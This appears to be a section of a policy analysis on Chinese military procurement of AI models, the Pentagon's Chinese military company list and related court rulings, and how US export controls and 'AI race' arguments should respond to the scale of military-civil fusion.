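Tenders show what the PLA wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 public PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. The PLA sought software to detect submarines, track satellites, produce deepfakes and help commanders make decisions. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others asked for models from DeepSeek, the Chinese company known for its low-cost open-weight models.

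Most of the requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues read this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting widely and does not expect every project to succeed. They also found that many requests required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, a barrier that seems at odds with the search for new suppliers. They stress that a request does not show whether anyone produced a workable system or the PLA adopted it.

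Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests would not give a success rate. The requests include early statements of intent and calls for price quotations, so a single project may appear more than once. Awards may also go unpublished, and CSET is missing a set of them from early 2023.

More recent tenders name a wider range of models. In April, the House Select Committee on China (2026) and the House Homeland Security Committee announced an inquiry into Chinese AI models. According to IANS, their November report cited an October 2024 notice that sought GLM, Zhipu's model family, for a military office network. A January 2026 notice sought servers for a command information system that could support both Qwen and DeepSeek. In May the PLA sought DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models for an internal network with no internet connection, and in July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber training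 range, to support "intelligent attack".

The committees also reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company. Such a channel would be a more direct relationship than downloading a model, but the committees did not say what the visitors discussed.

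The best source on contracts involving DeepSeek is the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025. It found dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models, a small number for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts.

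One of the largest contracts went to 100 Trust, a private firm from Shanxi province. It sells computing hardware built mainly on Huawei's processors and AI chips, and it is cleared for classified work. This is an example of a commercial firm supplying the PLA, but because the contract is with 100 Trust, it is not evidence that DeepSeek itself works for the military.

There is much less evidence of fielded capability. The TB-001 shows that a nontraditional vendor's drone can reach operational units. Kania also mentions reports that troops in the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, trained for urban warfare with the RoboMaster S1, a small ground robot from the drone company DJI. The clearest case of actual language model use is in design work. A senior engineer at a state-owned aircraft institute, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using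 DeepSeek for aeronautical research.

Some military trials of DeepSeek have begun, according to the Jamestown Foundation, and PLA researchers disagree about how useful it is. Supporters at the National University of Defense Technology praise its low computing needs and its ability to run on Chinese chips. Experts at an army artillery academy say DeepSeek's R1 model is too big for small autonomous platforms. Critics also say the V3 model reasons less deeply than R1 and sometimes gives dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other defence institutes complain of unstable response times and of tests too small to support firm conclusions.

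The congressional committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. That is weak evidence that none has happened, since operations are what outsiders are least likely to see. The tenders that Probasco and colleagues analysed are no longer accessible online, so other researchers cannot easily check them or find out which ones led to a working system.

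## What the argument means for US policy and talk of an AI race

If only a small share of Chinese companies work with the PLA, American measures aimed at all of them will mostly hit firms that don't. Kania and Laskai therefore want Washington to act against specific conduct, such as stealing intellectual property or secretly passing technology to the military, and to stop treating fusion itself as the offence. They reject general "decoupling", the separation of the two countries' economies and research. The CNAS brief is mostly about describing fusion accurately. Their practical proposals, in the companion Defense One article *A Sharper Approach to China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy Begins by Dispelling Myths*, are better research security, stronger cybersecurity in critical industries and prosecutions of people who break the law.

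Kania and Laskai also propose to "drive a wedge" between Beijing and the technology companies it depends on. Companies can usually earn more in world markets than from the PLA, so access to the American market gives Washington leverage. Companies with transparent ownership, an accountable board and a record of avoiding party-building could get faster approval to invest in the United States or buy controlled goods. Those with an internal party secretary or evidence of fusion work would face closer scrutiny. Indiscriminate decoupling would remove this leverage, because a company that expects to lose the American market whatever it does gives up nothing by selling to the PLA.

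The logic is sound, but the fast lane might be open to almost no companies. Kania and Laskai describe party committees inside technology companies as one of Xi's main tools of control, and a company can hardly expel its committee to please the US government. They also concede that blacklists need constant intelligence work and that Washington would usually be "playing catch-up".

### The visa proclamation

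Kania and Laskai's main example of a badly aimed measure is President Trump's proclamation of May 2020, which barred Chinese students and researchers with links to universities involved in fusion. By September 2020 the government had cancelled about 1,000 visas. Kania and Laskai criticise the proclamation for defining fusion narrowly as technology transfer. They also object that technology leaks through many channels, legal and illegal, and that many of the people involved have no visible connection to fusion. A test based on university links can therefore exclude harmless students and admit people who pose a risk. They also wanted the government to explain how it judged risk.

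Weinstein defended the proclamation in her Foreign Policy reply. She saw its narrow definition as a strength, because a legal measure needs a workable test rather than a full account of Chinese industrial policy. She also cited an estimate that the proclamation affected only 3,000 to 5,000 students, far fewer than a general ban would have.

That number counters the charge that the measure was sweeping, but it can't show that officials excluded the right 3,000 to 5,000 people. The definition can't show that either, because officials decide which universities count as supporters of fusion, and Washington did not publish a list. CSET's later contract data show that universities without prominent military links also won PLA AI contracts, which makes the selection look even harder.

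The proclamation has no expiry date. It stays in force until a president revokes it, and Biden did not.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Pentagon to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what suppliers may sell to named foreign organisations, but a listing under Section 1260H does not stop American firms from selling to the company.

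The Section 1260H list mainly restricts federal money. The Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security may not contract with listed companies, and the Department of Energy may not give them certain grants and loans. From 30 June 2027, the Pentagon also may not buy their products through contractors, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The Pentagon may not fund basic research that a university does with a listed company. Another law bars the Pentagon's contractors from hiring lobbyists who also work for a listed company.

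A company can qualify through ownership by, or affiliation with, certain Chinese state bodies. It can also qualify as a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base", a category that Congress widened in December 2024. Grounds for calling a company a contributor now include:

- an affiliation with the PLA, the defence industry regulator or the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees technology and industrial policy;
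- help knowingly received through science or industrial programmes linked to military planning, including selection as a "Single Champion", a government title for leading manufacturers;
- a location in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone, or an affiliation with one.

The June 2026 update raised the total from roughly 130 entities to 188, as Didi Tang (2026) of the Associated Press reported in *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD as aiding Chinese military*. It added Alibaba, Baidu and the electric-car maker BYD. Tencent had been on the list since 2025, so the Pentagon has now named three of China's most prominent AI companies, Fortune (2026) noted. Alibaba replied that it was "not a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy". Baidu called the suggestion "entirely baseless".

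The published reasons are short. In the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), the Pentagon says that Alibaba is indirectly affiliated with the agency that supervises state-owned enterprises, and that it contributes to fusion "because it is affiliated with MIIT". It gives the same two reasons for Baidu. Neither entry names a product, a contract or a military customer. For the drone maker JOUAV, which won 12 contracts in CSET's data, the Pentagon does claim a direct affiliation with the PLA.

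Kania and Laskai had published more specific evidence five years earlier. Besides describing Baidu's laboratory with CETC, they reported that Alibaba's cloud business had apparently supported data centres meant to promote fusion, and that an Alibaba vice president had taken part in a military conference on big data. This evidence is more relevant to whether either company supplies the PLA than a tie to an industry ministry is, though it doesn't prove that either does.

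It is unclear from the entries what the affiliation with MIIT is. If ordinary dealings with the ministry are enough, nearly every large Chinese technology company qualifies, and Myth 4 becomes true by definition. Kania and Laskai wanted rules clear enough for companies to know which conduct would bring penalties. A listing on that basis would not work as an incentive, because Alibaba could close a joint laboratory with a defence group but can't stop dealing with its own government's industry ministry.

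The Pentagon can reasonably answer that outsiders can't see classified procurement, and that a warning issued only after proof of a weapons contract would come too late. Its unpublished evidence may also be stronger than its published reasons. But that makes the list a warning about possible access, and buyers shouldn't read it as a finding that a listed company works for the PLA.

The commercial effect of blacklisting has varied. Kania and Laskai wrote in 2021 that it could make a company's shares "plummet overnight". Alibaba's American shares were down about 1 percent on the afternoon of the announcement and Baidu's about 2 percent. Investors had some warning, because in February the Pentagon had briefly posted and then withdrawn a version of the list naming both companies. The drug-services company WuXi AppTec suffered much more, as customers ended, paused or moved projects within weeks.

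### What the courts have required

WuXi was also the first of the new additions to win in court. On 7 August 2026 Judge James Boasberg blocked its listing while the case continued, finding factual errors in all three of the Pentagon's reasons. The Pentagon had claimed, based on a web page, that a state arms company held 5.32 percent of WuXi, but that figure was the share of one fund's portfolio invested in WuXi. The fund's stake was worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001 percent of the company. The Pentagon's evidence of a PLA affiliation was one drug study at a PLA hospital. A European company had applied to run the study, and a WuXi subsidiary was an outside laboratory for it.

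The Pentagon removed WuXi from its military company list in November. Its notice left open the possibility of listing the company again, according to *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Boasberg had already said the Pentagon could do so if it described the evidence accurately and explained why the company met the legal test.

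The drone maker DJI had a more mixed result a week after Boasberg's order. Judge Bradley Garcia (2026), writing for a federal appeals court in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, accepted the Pentagon's finding that DJI knowingly received help through China's military planning system. A planning agency with military connections had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", a status that brings tax breaks and subsidies. The court accepted a news article about those benefits as sufficient evidence that DJI received them, because judges defer heavily to an agency's reading of the facts.

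But the Pentagon had also concluded that DJI "contributes" to China's defence industry, and it had blacked out every word of its explanation. Garcia held that a lower court could not supply its own reasons for that conclusion. He sent the case back so that the lower court could examine the classified evidence.

Both sides in DJI's case agreed that contribution is a separate requirement, so Garcia assumed this without deciding it. The question matters a great deal for Alibaba and Baidu, because if contribution isn't a separate requirement, the Pentagon may only have to show that they are affiliated with MIIT, and not that they also make some contribution to the defence industry.

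On 18 August, Garcia (2026) ruled in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* on the procedure for listing Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. Before listing a company, the Pentagon must normally notify it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The Pentagon argued that advance notice would let companies hide their ties by spinning off assets or concealing who owns them. Garcia found no specific reason to expect that of Hesai, which had already been on the list and so would have learned nothing new from a warning. The Pentagon may have a better case for secrecy the first time it lists a company. Both DJI and Hesai remain listed for now.

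Alibaba sued in June, claiming that its designation is unconstitutionally vague and that it had no fair hearing. Baptista and Chen (2026) report in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* that the injunction Alibaba won on 26 October covers only the lobbying rule. Lobbyists can work for both Alibaba and a Pentagon contractor, but Alibaba stays on the list while it challenges the designation.

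These rulings require the Pentagon to get its facts right, explain its decisions and hear from the company, but not to prove that the company sells to the PLA. Judges have also set a low threshold for the evidence. The Pentagon could therefore document its decisions more accurately and still keep a list that is just as broad.

### Export controls

Some American export controls on China depend on the customer and require a licence if the buyer is on a list or the product will have a military use. Others apply to the whole country and require a licence even if the buyer has no known connection to the PLA. Kania and Laskai mention the Entity List but do not discuss controls on AI chips, so what follows is inference from their argument.

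The Commerce Department's military end-user rule of April 2020 follows the first design. It extended an existing control on military uses in China to military users, including firms whose work is intended to support military uses. Military-civil fusion makes this rule harder to apply, because the exporter has to find out what its customer does for the PLA. On the same day, the department abolished a licence exemption for civilian buyers, saying that the countries concerned were increasingly integrating civilian and military technology development.

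The chip rules of October 2022 apply to all of China. They require licences for the most advanced AI chips going there and for equipment used to make advanced chips there. In explaining the rules, officials named fusion as part of the military modernization they wanted to hinder. They also cited dangers, such as weapons design on supercomputers, that don't depend on how many private firms work with the PLA.

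US policy has since moved both towards and away from judging buyers individually. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider some chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, so the individual buyer matters again. But a rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, requires exporters to get a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres, even outside China, that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule applies based on the customer's nationality, so it also covers companies with no military work.

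If fusion were total, country-wide controls would be the obvious choice, since every sale would be a sale to a potential military supplier. Farrow, a US Air Force captain, comes close to this view in *Modernization and the Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*. He writes that fusion lets Beijing turn technological investment into military applications "rapidly and efficiently", and he wants the United States to disrupt it. If fusion is limited, as Kania and Laskai argue, controls on particular customers look better. But to target those customers, officials must know who the military suppliers are, and AI suppliers are often small and not on any list.

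The case for country-wide controls depends on how many firms supply the PLA and how many of those suppliers officials can identify. Suppose that 1,000 Chinese firms want a chip and 20 of them supply the PLA. If officials can identify half of those 20, targeted controls miss ten. Country-wide controls stop those ten as well, but they also block 980 civilian buyers. They are justified only if one missed military sale does at least 98 times as much harm as one blocked civilian sale. If 200 of the firms supplied the PLA and officials could still identify half, that ratio would fall to eight. If 20 did and officials could identify only two, it would be about 54.

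So the brief's evidence of low participation greatly weakens the case for country-wide controls. But whether those controls are justified also depends on how well officials can identify suppliers and how much damage one sale can do. The example assumes that nobody resells the chips. If civilian buyers pass them on, the chips can reach military suppliers despite targeted controls, even where officials have identified every such supplier.

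The leak looks large. CSET counted 1,560 winners of AI-related contracts in two years, while the Pentagon's list contains 188 entities from all industries, so the list could cover at most about 12 percent of the winners. The comparison is unfair to the list, which includes only companies operating in the United States, but it gives an idea of how many names a targeted system would have to track.

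Country-wide controls avoid most of that work, but they reduce American firms' sales, give Chinese buyers a reason to support domestic chipmakers and restrict research with no military purpose. They also remove the incentive that Kania and Laskai wanted to create, because a company can't gain access to chips by keeping away from the PLA. Neither kind of control does much to restrict a model whose weights are already public.

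### Whether commercial AI is a military race

The argument for an AI race between the two countries often runs as follows:

1. Better AI brings a military advantage.
2. Whatever Chinese companies build will reach the PLA.
3. So competition between American and Chinese AI companies is already a military race.

Kania and Laskai do not discuss such a race, and their evidence is relevant only to the second step. Someone could accept all of it and still believe that AI will decide wars. In her 2023 testimony, Kania said that fusion was concentrated on new technologies "where American advantage is neither assured nor unassailable", which does not support ignoring the competition.

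The House Select Committee on China treats the second step as close to settled. In a December 2025 letter, it urged the Pentagon to list more firms that support fusion, in fields including large AI models (House Select Committee on China, 2025). After the June update, it said American companies should stop doing business with all listed firms, "otherwise they are enabling China's military ascendance".

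James Tysse, who represented Hesai, thinks the government interprets fusion too broadly. He told Todd (2026) in *Litigators of the Week* that its reading of the law would take in "essentially any technology companies operating in China, even American ones". He has a client to defend, but his objection is a good one. If every technology company in China counts as a contributor to fusion, the label does not show which of them are helping the PLA.

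Open-weight models are a bigger problem for Kania and Laskai's position than anything the committee has said, because the PLA's contractors can use them without the developer's cooperation. For these models, the second step is now nearly true whether or not military-civil fusion succeeds. Rewarding Alibaba for refusing military contracts would not keep its Qwen models off military networks.

But publishing model weights also weakens the argument that this amounts to a race. The US military and the PLA can both download weights published in either country, so those models give neither side much of a lead. An advantage would have to come from the computing power to run them, from better models that companies keep private, or from skill in fitting a model to sensors, weapons and staff work. The PLA still needs willing suppliers and competent buyers for that fitting, so the brief's account of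 licences, secrecy rules and favoured state companies still applies to it.

The second step also applies to the United States at least as well as to China. Kania and Laskai point out that leading American companies have pursued military work much more openly than their Chinese counterparts. Amazon and Microsoft competed for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud-computing contract, and Google kept looking for other defence projects after it withdrew from Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. A Chinese strategist could use these examples to argue that whatever Silicon Valley builds will reach the Pentagon. If both sides reason this way, each will treat the other's commercial progress as a military threat, even where neither country's armed forces have adopted the technology.

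Kania and Laskai worry that Americans who overestimate military-civil fusion will start to copy it. They warn that calls for a similarly state-driven approach could backfire, because the United States would adopt policies that have not worked well in China and neglect the American strengths that Chinese reformers have been trying to learn from.
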